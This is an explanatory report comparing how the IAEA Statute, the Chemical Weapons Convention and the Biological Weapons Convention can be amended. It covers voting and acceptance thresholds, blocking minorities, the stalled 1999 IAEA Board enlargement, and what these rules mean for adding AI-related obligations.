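# Amending the IAEA Statute, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention: the rules, the record and what they imply for AI obligations

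## What are the three treaties, and what counts as amending one?

The Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) cover nuclear, biological and chemical technology, and nearly every state belongs to each of them. The Statute dates from 1956, the BWC from 1972 and the CWC from 1993. Each treaty has an article on how states may change its text, and the three articles have little in common.

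People now ask whether these treaties could include obligations on artificial intelligence, partly because OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that advanced AI would eventually need something like the IAEA. A more immediate reason is the use of AI in biology. In August 2026 the chair of a BWC working group warned delegates about AI-designed viruses that had never existed in nature (CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026). *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) calls for measures to strengthen the convention to cover AI-enabled risks. The treaties already have members and regular meetings, and the IAEA and the CWC also have inspectors, so adding to them can look easier than creating a new treaty.

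### The IAEA Statute

The Statute is the IAEA's charter. A conference at United Nations headquarters approved the text on 23 October 1956, and it took effect on 29 July 1957, once eighteen states had ratified it. Those eighteen had to include at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). The United States government is the depositary, meaning the government or official that receives each state's formal consent and notifies the others. The General Conference, where every member state has one vote, and the 35-member Board of Governors set the agency's policy (IAEA, 2025).

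The Agency had 182 member states on 24 November 2026, according to the IAEA's *States' Participation in Major Agreements* (2026). The newest is Timor-Leste. China's state broadcaster reported that the General Conference approved its application on 14 September, but that Timor-Leste still had to deposit an instrument accepting the Statute before its membership took effect (央视新闻, *国际原子能机构批准东帝汶入会申请*, 2026).

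Members of the Agency have fairly few obligations. They pay a share of the budget, grant the Agency and its staff legal privileges, and "should" hand over whatever information they judge helpful. Joining does not oblige a state to open its nuclear plants to inspectors. Article III authorises the Agency to apply safeguards (the records, reports and inspections that check for military use) to material and projects that it supplies. The Agency may also apply them when the parties to another arrangement request it, or when a state requests it for its own activities. Article XII gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data", but only for a project or arrangement that the state has already placed under safeguards.

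The duty to accept inspection therefore comes from a separate safeguards agreement between the state and the IAEA. Most states have one because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires its parties without nuclear weapons to conclude one. A state can be under safeguards without being a member of the IAEA. The IAEA (2025) applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, with more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities. The IAEA's *List of Member States* (2024) listed only 180 members that November, so at least ten of the states under safeguards were not members.

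An amendment to the Statute that widened the Agency's mandate would permit it to inspect something new. Each state would still have to consent to the inspections in its own agreement, unless the amendment also imposed a direct duty on members. The present Statute contains very few such duties.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The CWC sets out the parties' duties and also creates the body that checks compliance, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. All the parties sit in the OPCW's Conference of the States Parties, a smaller Executive Council oversees the work between sessions, and a Technical Secretariat employs the inspectors. The treaty opened for signature on 13 January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997, with the Secretary-General of the United Nations as depositary. Palestine became the 193rd state party in 2018, which left Egypt,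 Israel, North Korea and South Sudan outside the treaty.

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC, 1993) bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It also obliges each party to destroy any such weapons it has, along with the plants that made them. A new party must make its first declarations within 30 days. After that it reports every year on relevant chemicals and facilities, and Article VI requires it to admit inspectors to those facilities. The level of scrutiny depends on which of three lists, called Schedules, a chemical appears in. Schedule 1 chemicals are subject to systematic inspection and monitoring with on-site instruments, while Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals are subject to data reporting and on-site checks. A government therefore accepts inspection by joining the CWC, without the second agreement that the IAEA system requires.

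### The Biological Weapons Convention

States could sign the BWC from 10 April 1972, and it took effect on 26 March 1975. Its depositaries are Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Counts of its parties differ by one. The convention's small secretariat, the BWC Implementation Support Unit, gave 187 in a November 2024 background paper, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2024). Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025, which should make 189, but SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* puts the total after those accessions at 190.

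Parties may not develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons, or help anyone else to do so. They had nine months from the convention's entry into force to destroy what they held or turn it to peaceful use, and they must enforce the bans on their own territory. No body exists to verify compliance, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation. A party that suspects another can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council. Review conferences have also agreed confidence-building measures, under which parties exchange information each year on such things as high-containment laboratories and unusual outbreaks. Many parties do not file, and 48 states had submitted by the 2017 deadline.

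No standing organisation runs the BWC. Its parties hold a Review Conference about every five years and, for now, a short meeting every December, both serviced by the Implementation Support Unit. The parties decide by consensus and sometimes achieve little. In December 2025 they could not agree on the annual meeting's programme of work or rules of procedure, and they adopted its report on the first of three scheduled days (BWC Meeting of States Parties, *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties*, 2025). Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, accepts the common criticism that the BWC lacks institutions and verification, but he gives it a large part of the credit for the fact that biological weapons never spread in the way many commentators feared.

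### The general purpose criterion

Both weapons conventions use a general purpose criterion, which bans any agent or toxic chemical unless the holder has it for a permitted purpose and in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The drafters did not rely on a list of banned agents because it would have gone out of date, and because many dangerous substances have ordinary uses.

The CWC version appears in Article II, which the OPCW publishes. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes, whatever its origin and however someone made it. It counts as a chemical weapon unless the holder intends it for one of four kinds of purpose:

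- peaceful work, such as industry, farming, research or medicine
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military uses that do not depend on toxicity as a method of warfare
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control

The chlorine a waterworks keeps to disinfect drinking water is lawful, but the same gas becomes a chemical weapon if an army loads it into shells. Under the quantity test, the amount held must also fit the stated purpose. A laboratory can justify a very small sample of nerve agent by the need to test gas masks, but not several tonnes.

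The Schedules determine only which chemicals parties must declare and open to routine inspection, not which chemicals are banned. A newly invented nerve agent would not be in any Schedule, so nobody would have to report it, but making any amount of it as a weapon would break the convention.

The BWC applies the same idea to microbes, other biological agents and toxins that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective, or other peaceful purposes". In CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Guthrie points out that this covers pathogens and toxins not yet discovered. The ban would also cover a virus designed with AI for use as a weapon.

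The drawback of this breadth is that legality depends on purpose, which inspectors cannot see directly. Much of the equipment for growing a vaccine strain could also grow a weapon, and any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry could make biological weapons, as NTI observes. The criterion also widens only what a ban covers. It creates no new duty to report, license or open a site to inspectors, so states that want such duties have to create them another way.

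### Adoption, acceptance and entry into force

An amendment is a formal change to a treaty's text, made under the treaty's own amendment article. It has three stages, which news reports often treat as one.

Suppose a treaty has 90 parties, and its amendment article requires acceptance by two-thirds of them, or 60. In 2027 the parties meet and all 90 vote for a new paragraph. This vote is called adoption, and it settles the wording but doesn't yet bind anyone. Each government then puts the paragraph through its own constitutional process, which in many countries means a vote in parliament. If that succeeds, the government deposits a signed instrument with the depositary. This step is called acceptance (ratification has the same effect). If 59 states have deposited instruments by 2035, the old text is still the law for everyone, including those 59. When the 60th instrument arrives in 2036,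 the amendment enters into force, meaning it becomes law for the states it binds.

An amendment can therefore be adopted unanimously and never take effect. Voting for it takes a delegation little effort, but acceptance requires ministers and legislators at home to spend time on it, and even a government that likes the amendment may never do so. Timor-Leste's admission to the IAEA also took two steps, a vote in Vienna and then a deposit, but only one government had to make the deposit, and it wanted to join.

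### Four ways to change a regime

Amendment is the most demanding way for states to change how a treaty regime works. They can also write a protocol, a separate agreement that adds to the treaty without changing its text and binds only the states that join it. In the 1990s, BWC parties began negotiating a legally binding protocol to strengthen the convention, but the talks stopped in 2001.

A decision of the parties, or of a body they have set up, needs no ratification. The BWC's current annual meetings, for example, rest on a decision of the 2022 Review Conference. The IAEA Statute goes further and lets the Board of Governors enlarge one of its definitions by a vote. Article XX defines "special fissionable materials" as plutonium-239, uranium-233, enriched uranium and any other fissionable material the Board may determine. Where a treaty grants no such power, a decision can organise work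 and make recommendations, but it cannot ordinarily impose a new legal duty. The CWC also has a procedure that falls between amendment and decision, which allows technical changes to the text of parts of its annexes without ratification.

The parties can also agree on what the existing words mean. Article I of the BWC does not mention the use of biological weapons, but in 1996 the Review Conference declared that use would also violate the convention, and the Implementation Support Unit now lists it among the prohibited acts. Lawyers call such an understanding a subsequent agreement, and anyone interpreting the treaty has to take it into account. The 1996 declaration was an easy case because a state would normally have to possess a weapon to use it, and the convention already bans possession. The further an interpretation departs from the text, the more it looks like an amendment made without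 following the amendment article, and a state that dislikes the result will object on that ground.

### Whom an amendment binds

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 contains the general law on amending treaties. Under Article 39, the parties to a treaty may amend it by agreement. Article 40 sets the default procedure for treaties with many parties, which applies unless the treaty provides otherwise. Under this procedure, every party must receive notice of a proposed amendment and may take part in negotiating it, and the amendment does not bind an existing party that has not agreed to it.

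Two versions of the treaty can therefore operate at once. States that accepted the amendment apply the new text among themselves, while the old text still governs their relations with states that did not. A state that joins later becomes party to the amended version, unless it says otherwise, but the old text governs its relations with states that did not accept the amendment. Article 41 also lets a smaller group of parties change the treaty among themselves, provided that the treaty does not forbid this and that the change neither harms the other parties' rights nor defeats the treaty's purpose. The Vienna Convention took effect only in 1980 and does not apply to earlier treaties, so its rules apply to the IAEA Statute and the BWC insofar as they reflect customary law.

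These rules are in any case only defaults, and the IAEA's founders chose a different one. Once enough members have accepted an amendment to the Statute, it comes into force for every member, including any that voted against it. A member unwilling to accept the change may withdraw from the Agency. An amendment to the CWC also binds every party once it meets the treaty's conditions, but these are much harder to satisfy. The BWC stays close to the default. Under Article XI, once a majority of the parties have accepted an amendment, it takes effect only for the states that have accepted it, and for any other state on the day that state accepts it.

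## What must happen, step by step, for an amendment to take effect?

Any state that belongs to one of the three treaties may propose an amendment to it without a co-sponsor. After that, the procedures differ. An amendment to the IAEA Statute goes to the yearly conference of all members and then to national governments. The CWC requires a special conference, where a single vote against the text defeats it. The BWC covers amendment in two sentences and doesn't require a meeting. Most of the thresholds are fractions of the membership, so the number of states needed changes as states join or leave.

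### The IAEA Statute, Article XVIII

The Director General, who heads the Agency's staff, must send certified copies of a proposed amendment to every member at least 90 days before the General Conference considers it. The conference meets once a year. Its 2026 session opened in Vienna on 14 September, according to Jornal Económico's *Timor-Leste adere à Agência de Energia Atómica e à Convenção sobre Munições* (2026), so the Director General had to send any proposal for that session by about mid-June. A sponsor who missed the date would have to wait a year, unless the Board of Governors or a majority of members asked for a special session.

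The Board then comments on the amendment, deciding its view by a simple majority of those voting. The conference must consider the Board's observations before approving an amendment, but it can approve one that the Board opposes. The Board's opinion probably still has considerable influence, since its seats include ten for the states most advanced in atomic technology. A hostile Board might also try to delay an amendment by submitting no observations. The text of the Statute published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies sets no deadline for them, and lawyers could argue about whether the conference may vote without them.

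Adoption takes two-thirds of the members present and voting. If all 182 members voted, 122 would have to vote yes. The quorum is a majority of members, which is 92. If exactly 92 members attended and voted, 62 votes would be enough, or about a third of the membership. Some members may be unable to vote, because under Article XIX a member loses its vote when its arrears reach the amount it owed for the previous two years. The conference can restore the vote if the failure to pay was beyond the member's control.

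Article XVIII also allows a general review of the Statute. A simple majority of those voting can schedule one for the following year's conference, but any resulting change would still have to go through the ordinary amendment procedure.

The acceptance stage is harder, because the two-thirds requirement now applies to all members, including those that stayed away, abstained or had lost their vote. Two-thirds of 182 is 121.33, so 122 governments must deposit an instrument of acceptance with the United States. This target can change after the vote, and a leaflet from the IAEA's legal office notes that it keeps rising as the membership grows. The IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025) put it at 120 in July 2025, based on 180 members. Timor-Leste's entry raised it from 121 to 122.

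A new member accepts the Statute as it stands. Until it separately accepts a pending amendment, it increases the number of members but not the number of acceptances, and every three new members raise the number of acceptances required by two. A member that left in protest at an amendment would lower that requirement, making the amendment slightly easier to bring into force.

The Statute sets no time limit for acceptance. Members have amended it this way three times, in 1963, 1973 and 1989. An amendment from 1999 had only 68 acceptances by June 2025.

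When the last required instrument arrives, the amendment binds all 182 members, including up to 60 that have not accepted it.

The drafters of the IAEA Statute had a milder model available in the constitution of the International Refugee Organization, a United Nations body of the 1940s. That constitution required almost the same pair of two-thirds majorities, but amendments involving new obligations would bind each member "only on acceptance by it". The IAEA Statute has no such exception, so an amendment that required members to report something new would also bind members that had not accepted it.

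A member can withdraw over an amendment by giving written notice to the United States government, with no reason or waiting period required. This was a concession when the Statute was new, because members otherwise had to stay for five years. Since July 1962 any member has been able to leave at any time, so the separate right to leave over an amendment is now redundant. North Korea, for example, left in 1994 after twenty years as a member.

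A state that leaves still owes its budget contribution for that year and remains bound by its agreements on projects the Agency has assisted. Its safeguards agreement under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also continues for as long as it belongs to that treaty. A member could instead stay and ignore the amended rule. If it did so persistently, the General Conference could suspend its rights and privileges by a two-thirds vote, on the Board's recommendation.

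### The Chemical Weapons Convention, Article XV

The sponsor of a CWC amendment sends the text to the Director-General of the OPCW, who circulates it to all the parties and to the depositary. Only an Amendment Conference may consider the amendment, and the conference meets only if at least one-third of the parties (65 of 193) tell the Director-General within 30 days of circulation that they support further consideration.

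Silence counts as a refusal at this point. Thirty days is not long for a foreign ministry that has to consult its defence ministry and its chemical industry, so a sensible sponsor would secure the support of most of the 65 states before sending the text to The Hague. A government that replies in favour commits itself to little, since it can still vote against the amendment at the conference.

By default, the Amendment Conference is held immediately after the next regular session of the Conference of the States Parties. The states that requested it may ask for an earlier date, but it cannot open less than 60 days after the Director-General circulates the proposed amendment. For a text circulated on 1 March, the replies would be due by 31 March and the conference could open on 30 April at the earliest.

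To adopt the amendment under Article XV, a majority of all the parties must vote yes and none may vote no. At least 97 of the 193 parties must therefore be present and vote yes, while the other 96 may abstain or be absent. This is close to consensus, the usual practice in arms control. In a consensus decision, however, the chair asks whether anyone objects, and silence is enough.

Every state that voted yes must then ratify or accept the amendment. Thirty days after the last of them deposits its instrument, the amendment enters into force for all the parties, including those that did not vote for it. *Article XV Amendments*, the text on the United States government's CWC website, contains no deadline for these ratifications and no way to proceed without a missing one. (Administrative and technical changes to most parts of the annexes follow a simpler procedure without ratification.)

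A CWC party can stop an amendment by voting no. Once the conference has adopted the text, a party that abstained has no further say. It could leave the treaty under Article XVI on 90 days' notice, but only if it decides that extraordinary events connected with the treaty's subject have put its supreme interests at risk, which few governments would want to say about an amendment they had let through.

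### The Biological Weapons Convention, Article XI

A majority of the parties must accept a BWC amendment before it takes effect, and it binds only those that accept it. *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), counts 189 parties, so a majority is 95. SIPRI counts 190, which would make it 96.

Article XI of the Biological Weapons Convention, reproduced in NTI's *BTWC Text*, brings amendments into force only for "each State Party accepting the amendments". The overview's one-line summary, that amendments enter into force for each party upon acceptance by a majority, is misleading because it could be read to mean that 95 states can bind the other 94.

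Article XI sets no notice period, forum, adoption vote or deadline. Read literally, it would allow one party to send a draft to all the others and 95 governments to accept it without meeting. The Vienna Convention's default rules on notice and negotiation might still apply as customary law. Even if they don't, a meeting would be hard to avoid in practice, because 95 governments have to accept exactly the same words.

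The parties to the BWC would naturally settle an amendment's text at a Review Conference, where they customarily decide by consensus. A single delegation can therefore block its adoption. This obstacle comes from the parties' practice, not from Article XI. The Vienna Convention's default for adopting a treaty text at an international conference is a two-thirds vote. Supporters who failed to get consensus could in theory agree a text among themselves and open it for acceptance, but the excluded states would certainly dispute whether the result was an amendment.

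An adopted amendment to the BWC doesn't apply to a party that doesn't accept it. That party stays in the convention with its existing obligations. It could withdraw by giving three months' notice and a statement of the extraordinary events behind its decision, but it would hardly need to do so to avoid the amendment.

### The thresholds side by side

The figures below use 182 IAEA members, 193 CWC parties and 189 BWC parties. The row on blocking assumes that every state takes part.

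| | IAEA Statute, Article XVIII | CWC, Article XV(1)–(3) | BWC, Article XI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may propose | Any member | Any party | Any party |
| Before the vote | 90 days' notice; observations by the Board | 65 parties must support a conference within 30 days | Nothing prescribed |
| Where states consider it | General Conference | Amendment Conference only | Nothing prescribed |
| Vote to adopt | Two-thirds of those present and voting (122 if all vote) | At least 97 yes votes and no negative vote | Nothing prescribed |
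| Acceptances needed | 122 | Every state that voted yes, so at least 97 | 95 |
| Whom it binds | All members | All parties | Only parties that accept |
| Most states it can bind without their acceptance | 60 | 96 | 0 |
| Fewest states that can block it | 61 | 1 | 95 |
| What a dissenter can do | Withdraw by written notice | Vote no | Decline to accept |

### Who can block an amendment?

Suppose that, in each of the three treaties, 130 states want an amendment, five firmly oppose it, and the rest have no strong view. In the IAEA, the five lose the vote, and the amendment binds them too once 122 states have accepted it. In the CWC, any one of the five can block the amendment at the Amendment Conference. In the BWC, if the supporters get a text past the consensus rule, the amendment takes effect for them once 95 of them have accepted it, but it does not bind the five.

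No single IAEA member has a legal veto. At the acceptance stage, 61 members can stop an amendment, either by refusing it or by never completing the paperwork. Opponents can block it with fewer votes at the General Conference if attendance is low. With 92 members voting, 31 votes against would be enough.

A treaty can give particular states a veto over amendments. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water gave one to each of its original parties, the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union. A majority of all parties, including all three original parties, must approve an amendment, and the same states must ratify it before it can take effect. No other state could block an amendment alone. The treaty's text is in the British parliamentary record, Hansard's *HC Deb 25 July 1963 vol 681 c1961* (1963).

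The IAEA Statute and the BWC gave named states a special role in bringing the treaty into force, but no privilege over amendments. The BWC, for example, needed 22 ratifications, including those of all three depositaries, to enter into force. A large state that opposes an IAEA amendment has to rely on political pressure, such as lobbying other governments not to accept it or threatening to leave and stop contributing to the budget.

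Under the CWC, any party can block an amendment by voting no at the conference, and any party that votes yes can still block it afterwards by not ratifying it. A delegation that votes no does so in front of the other parties and has to answer for it, so a government with mild doubts may prefer to abstain. Failing to ratify attracts much less attention. A government can vote yes, take the credit, and never find parliamentary time for ratification. Other states would find it hard to tell whether it was obstructing the amendment or just had an ordinary backlog.

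A BWC amendment binds only the parties that accept it, and no single party can stop it from taking effect for the others. Stopping it would require 95 parties, more than half of the membership, to withhold acceptance. Blocking is easier at the earlier meeting, which works by consensus, so a state that wanted to stop an amendment would concentrate on keeping the parties from agreeing on a text there.

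### Abstainers and slow ratifiers under the CWC

A CWC party that abstains or stays away gives up both of its vetoes. If 97 parties vote yes and all of them ratify, the amendment binds the other 96 on the same day as the 97, even if their parliaments have never seen it. The legal justification is that each of them consented to Article XV when it joined. The rule is still awkward for a country whose constitution requires its legislature to approve new treaty obligations, because its diplomats could commit it without that approval by abstaining.

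When the United States Senate approved the CWC in 1997, it set a condition that an American representative must attend every Amendment Conference and vote yes or no on each proposed amendment. The same condition requires the President to submit any adopted amendment to the Senate. A no vote by the United States defeats an amendment, and if the United States votes yes, the amendment cannot take effect until two-thirds of the senators voting approve it. As long as the United States remains a party and keeps to that condition, the Senate can in effect veto any amendment to the CWC.

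A state that joins the CWC after the vote on an amendment does not delay the amendment. Only the states that voted yes have to ratify it, and it then binds every party, including the new one. Under the IAEA rule, by contrast, each new member can raise the number of ratifications needed.

Broad support can make a CWC amendment slower to take effect, because every state that votes yes must ratify it. Suppose each of those states has a 98 per cent chance of ratifying within ten years, independently of the others. If 97 states vote yes, the chance that all of them ratify in time is 0.98 to the power of 97, or about 14 per cent. If all 193 parties vote yes, it falls to about 2 per cent.

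If each of the 182 members independently had a 70 per cent chance of accepting an amendment, the amendment would have roughly an 83 per cent chance of taking effect under the IAEA rule, because 122 acceptances are enough and no particular government has to accept. These percentages are only illustrations, and real governments don't act independently. A state may ratify because its neighbours have, and sponsors can put pressure on the last few holdouts once everyone knows who they are. Even so, the difference between needing most states and needing every state in a group would remain.

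A sponsor who cared only about speed would seek yes votes from 97 governments that ratify quickly and reliably, and ask the rest to abstain. Few governments would be likely to agree to abstain, because they would take on new duties without having voted for them, and without the power that yes voters have to delay the amendment.

War, a coup or a long political deadlock in one of the states that voted yes could hold up the amendment for the other 192 parties indefinitely. Article XV has no procedure for such a state to change its vote later, or for the others to waive the need for its ratification. The article also does not settle whether that ratification would still be needed if the state withdrew from the CWC first, though lawyers could reasonably argue that it would not, since the state would no longer be a party.

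### When a BWC amendment divides the parties

Suppose a BWC amendment required each party to admit inspectors to laboratories that design viruses with AI, and 95 of the 189 parties accepted it. The new duty would apply only among those 95, while the existing ban on biological weapons would continue to bind all 189. Together, the parties form 17,766 pairs, and the new duty would apply in 4,465 of them, about a quarter.

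The quarter that stays out might well include the states that most need inspecting. Governments that expect to pass an inspection have the least reason to stay out, while a government with something to hide can lawfully decline. Each of the 95 would also know that rivals outside the amendment were keeping their laboratories closed, which could discourage states from accepting it. The advantage of the split is that the willing states could begin, and others could join one at a time as they saw how the inspections worked. Under the CWC rule, a single opponent would have left all of them with the old text.

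Someone would have to hire the inspectors, approve their budget and receive their reports. If the BWC's regular meetings did this, states that had rejected the inspections could hold up decisions about them, because those meetings include all the parties and work by consensus. The amendment would need to create a separate body in which only the accepting states took part, which would make it look much like a protocol.

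The same rule makes the BWC hard to weaken. If 95 parties accepted an amendment that permitted some kind of biological weapon, it would apply only among themselves, and each would still owe the full ban to the 94 parties that had refused. Possessing the weapon would breach that obligation, so the permission would be useless until every party had accepted it.

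## Why is the 1999 amendment to the IAEA Statute still not in force?

The IAEA's members have approved five amendments to the Statute. Three are in force, but the other two, both approved on 1 October 1999, have not been accepted by enough members. Four of the five concern the size or make-up of the Board of Governors, and the fifth would let the Agency budget for two years at a time. None gives members a new duty, so using Article XVIII to add one on AI would be unprecedented.

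The 1999 amendment on the Board needs 122 acceptances and had 70 by the end of April 2026. Part of the shortfall is due to the Agency gaining members, which raises the number of acceptances required. But governments have also been far slower to accept this amendment than the earlier ones, and the list of those that have accepted it suggests neglect more than opposition.

### The three amendments that took effect

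The Board has designated seats and elected seats. The outgoing Board fills the designated seats each year, mainly with the states most advanced in nuclear technology. The General Conference fills the elected seats for two-year terms, taking geography into account. States were arguing about this system before the Agency existed. Israel complained about "so tortuous a method" when it saw the American draft of the Statute, according to Mayhew's *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (2026), a history of the Board based on the IAEA's archives.

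The first Board, in 1957, had 13 designated and 10 elected members. Africa and the Middle East formed a single area with one guaranteed elected seat. Many of its states believed that an unwritten understanding had promised them a second seat, but their other candidate lost the 1957 election. In 1961 the General Conference approved an amendment that added two elected seats and guaranteed the area three. At the same session it again elected no African state, and India called this "somewhat amazing, to put it mildly". As a stopgap, the Board invited Ghana and Tunisia to take part without a vote. The amendment came into force on 31 January 1963, according to the text the United States registered with the United Nations.

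The second amendment followed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave the Agency much more inspection work. A special committee began work in 1969 and had eight competing proposals by February 1970. Neither the committee nor the Board could choose among them, and the Board sent five texts to the General Conference without a recommendation. The Conference approved the Western-backed text by 54 votes to nine, with 13 abstentions, after the Soviet Union and its allies argued for a smaller Board. The amendment added nine seats to the Board and made Africa a separate area.

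The earlier amendment of Article VI took effect on 1 June 1973. The IAEA's *The Amendment of Article VI. A-D of the Statute* (1973) lists eleven acceptances in the last four months, including those Paraguay and Peru deposited on the final day. Designations to the Board had to take place at least 60 days before the General Conference's September session, so governments may have hurried to seat the larger Board that year.

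The third amendment only raised the number of "most advanced" states on the Board from nine to ten. China had joined the Agency on 1 January 1984, and members wanted to give it a designated seat without removing anyone. The Board recommended the change without discussion, and the General Conference approved it on 27 September 1984. The IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI.A.1 of the Statute* (1990) gives 28 December 1989 as the date it came into force. China had by then sat on the Board for five years, so nobody was waiting for the last acceptances.

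The table's membership figures for the first three amendments are approximate. Egypt gave the Board the 1963 and 1973 figures in 1983, and the 1989 figure is a count of the accession dates in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency*.

| Approved | Change | Size of Board | In force | Time taken | Members of the Agency | Acceptances needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
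| 1961 | Two more elected seats | 23 to 25 | 31 January 1963 | About 16 months | 75 | 50 |
| 1970 | Nine more seats, new areas | 25 to 34 | 1 June 1973 | About 32 months | 103 | 69 |
| 1984 | One more designated seat | 34 to 35 | 28 December 1989 | 63 months | 112 | 75 |
| 1999, Article VI | Eight more seats, list of areas | 35 to 43 | No | 27 years so far | 182 | 122 |
| 1999, Article XIV.A | Two-year budgets | No change | No | 27 years so far | 182 | 122 |

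Broad agreement on an amendment at adoption did not mean it would enter into force quickly. The 1970 amendment passed over the objections of a whole bloc and entered into force in less than three years, while the China amendment, which had no opponents, took nearly twice as long.

### How members arrived at the 1999 text

In 1977 Bangladesh, Egypt, Libya, Nigeria and Pakistan proposed adding five elected seats to the Agency's Board, three for Africa and two for the Middle East and South Asia. They based their case largely on membership numbers, since Africa had 25 of the Agency's 109 members but only 15 per cent of the Board's seats. The United Kingdom doubted that a larger Board would work efficiently, and by 1981 the United States and Canada were saying it did not need to grow at all.

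For two decades the General Conference asked the Board to hold more consultations, and the Board reported that it had done so. Spain and Italy each proposed schemes for a Board of 44 members. In 1988 a working group tried allocating seats by number of members, population, nuclear power, research capacity, uranium production and financial contribution, and concluded that no single factor would give a fair result. Delegations mostly sought a text everyone could support, although Senegal had pointed out in 1978 that the previous enlargement had passed by a vote.

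The search for consensus eventually joined two separate disputes, one over how many seats to add and the other over Israel, which had no route to a seat because it belonged to no regional group. In 1997 the Board's chairman, the Canadian ambassador, proposed a package of extra seats, criteria for designating members, and a list assigning every Agency member to an area. He meant the parts to take effect together or not at all. Japan turned the package into a formal amendment in 1998, and Slovenia modified it in 1999.

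Few delegations liked the whole package. The IAEA's *Article VI of the Statute* (1999) records that the European Union saw "no compelling reason" to enlarge the Board but would accept six more seats. The African group wanted at least seven, and the Middle East and South Asia group wanted eight. Delegations settled on eight during the General Conference, which approved the amendment without a vote on 1 October.

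The papers for the 2025 session, in the IAEA's *General Conference Documents*, still include a report on each of the 1999 amendments, although several speakers in 1999 thought the matter was over. In the IAEA's *Record of the Ninth Plenary Meeting* (1999), Morocco's ambassador, who had chaired the committee, said a long-standing problem had been resolved. That afternoon the American ambassador welcomed the removal of such a time-consuming issue from the agenda.

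### What the amendment would change

The amendment would increase the designated seats from 13 to 18 and the elected seats from 22 to 25. At present, the ten most advanced states receive designated seats wherever they are, and any area without one of those ten also gets one. The amendment would instead give each area a fixed number of designated seats, according to the text published by the IAEA.

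| Area | Elected seats now | Elected seats under the amendment | Designated seats under the amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Latin America | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Western Europe | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Africa | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Middle East and South Asia | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Far East | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Shared between areas | 2 | 3 | 0 |
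| Total | 22 | 25 | 18 |

Two of the three shared seats would go to members from Western Europe, Eastern Europe, or the Middle East and South Asia. Latin America and Eastern Europe would alternate in the third seat, starting with Latin America.

Even after two-thirds of the members accept the amendment, the Board cannot be enlarged until every member of the Agency has been placed in one of the eight areas. Under a new paragraph K, the Board must adopt a list of these placements and the General Conference must confirm it, each "by ninety per cent of those present and voting". In a leaflet urging governments to accept the amendment, the IAEA's lawyers therefore describe the 122 acceptances as only "a first step".

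Japan's original draft had required only two-thirds for the list. The Board's chairman, by then Slovenia's ambassador, proposed the higher figure while looking for something Arab governments could accept. In a note in the IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI of the Statute* (1999), he put the blocking minority at four votes in the Board and about ten in the General Conference. Today, 19 members could block the list in the Conference if all 182 voted, and four could still block it in the 35-member Board.

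Once the list exists, changing it would need the same 90 per cent majorities, plus a consensus within every area affected. Adding a newly admitted state would presumably count as a change, so an objection from one state in its area could leave it without a group, which is the problem the list was supposed to solve.

### The dispute over regional groups

The Statute lists eight areas but not the countries that belong to each. In practice the groups decide whom to admit. The African group kept South Africa out during apartheid and readmitted it afterwards. The chairman who drew up the 1997 package argued that a member outside every area could not sit on the Board, and that this conflicted with Article IV, which bases the Agency on "the sovereign equality of all its members" (text from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies).

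Israel's location would place it in the Middle East and South Asia group. In July 1998 Kuwait wrote on behalf of the Arab members that they could accept any solution that did not place Israel in that group before a comprehensive peace. A year later, all but two of the Arab ambassadors accepted paragraph K, with its 90 per cent threshold. Israel also accepted the paragraph, although it preferred the Japanese draft.

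The two sides seem to have agreed to the same text with different expectations. India, speaking for the Middle East and South Asia group, told the Board that the chairman had promised to make Israel's inclusion conditional on a successful end to the peace process. India asked for this assurance to be included in the Board's report, but the chairman proposed attaching the correspondence instead. After the adoption, Pakistan said that paragraph K depended on events in the Middle East, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Tenth Plenary Meeting* (1999). The United States had supported the package to get one excluded state onto the Board, and presumably did not expect that to wait for a peace settlement.

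Iran, Iraq and Syria refused to support the paragraph. Iran's delegate warned that the enlargement would fail if members could not agree on the list. He wanted the text to place confirmation of the list after the acceptances. Syria proposed splitting the sentence in two so that the new seats would no longer depend on the list. The president of the Conference put the text forward unchanged, and nobody called for a vote.

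Kazakhstan has joined Israel in pressing the issue. It also lacked a regional group, and after accepting the amendment in 2019 it campaigned for other states in the same position. In September 2023 it won a General Conference resolution on restoring the sovereign equality of members, by 99 votes to two with 16 abstentions. The Astana Times reported that the resolution included a list of 17 countries outside the regional groups, the first such list in the Agency's history. The resolution also called on members to ratify the 1999 amendment promptly. A Group of Friends of Arealess Member States, chaired by Slovenia, was to take the campaign further.

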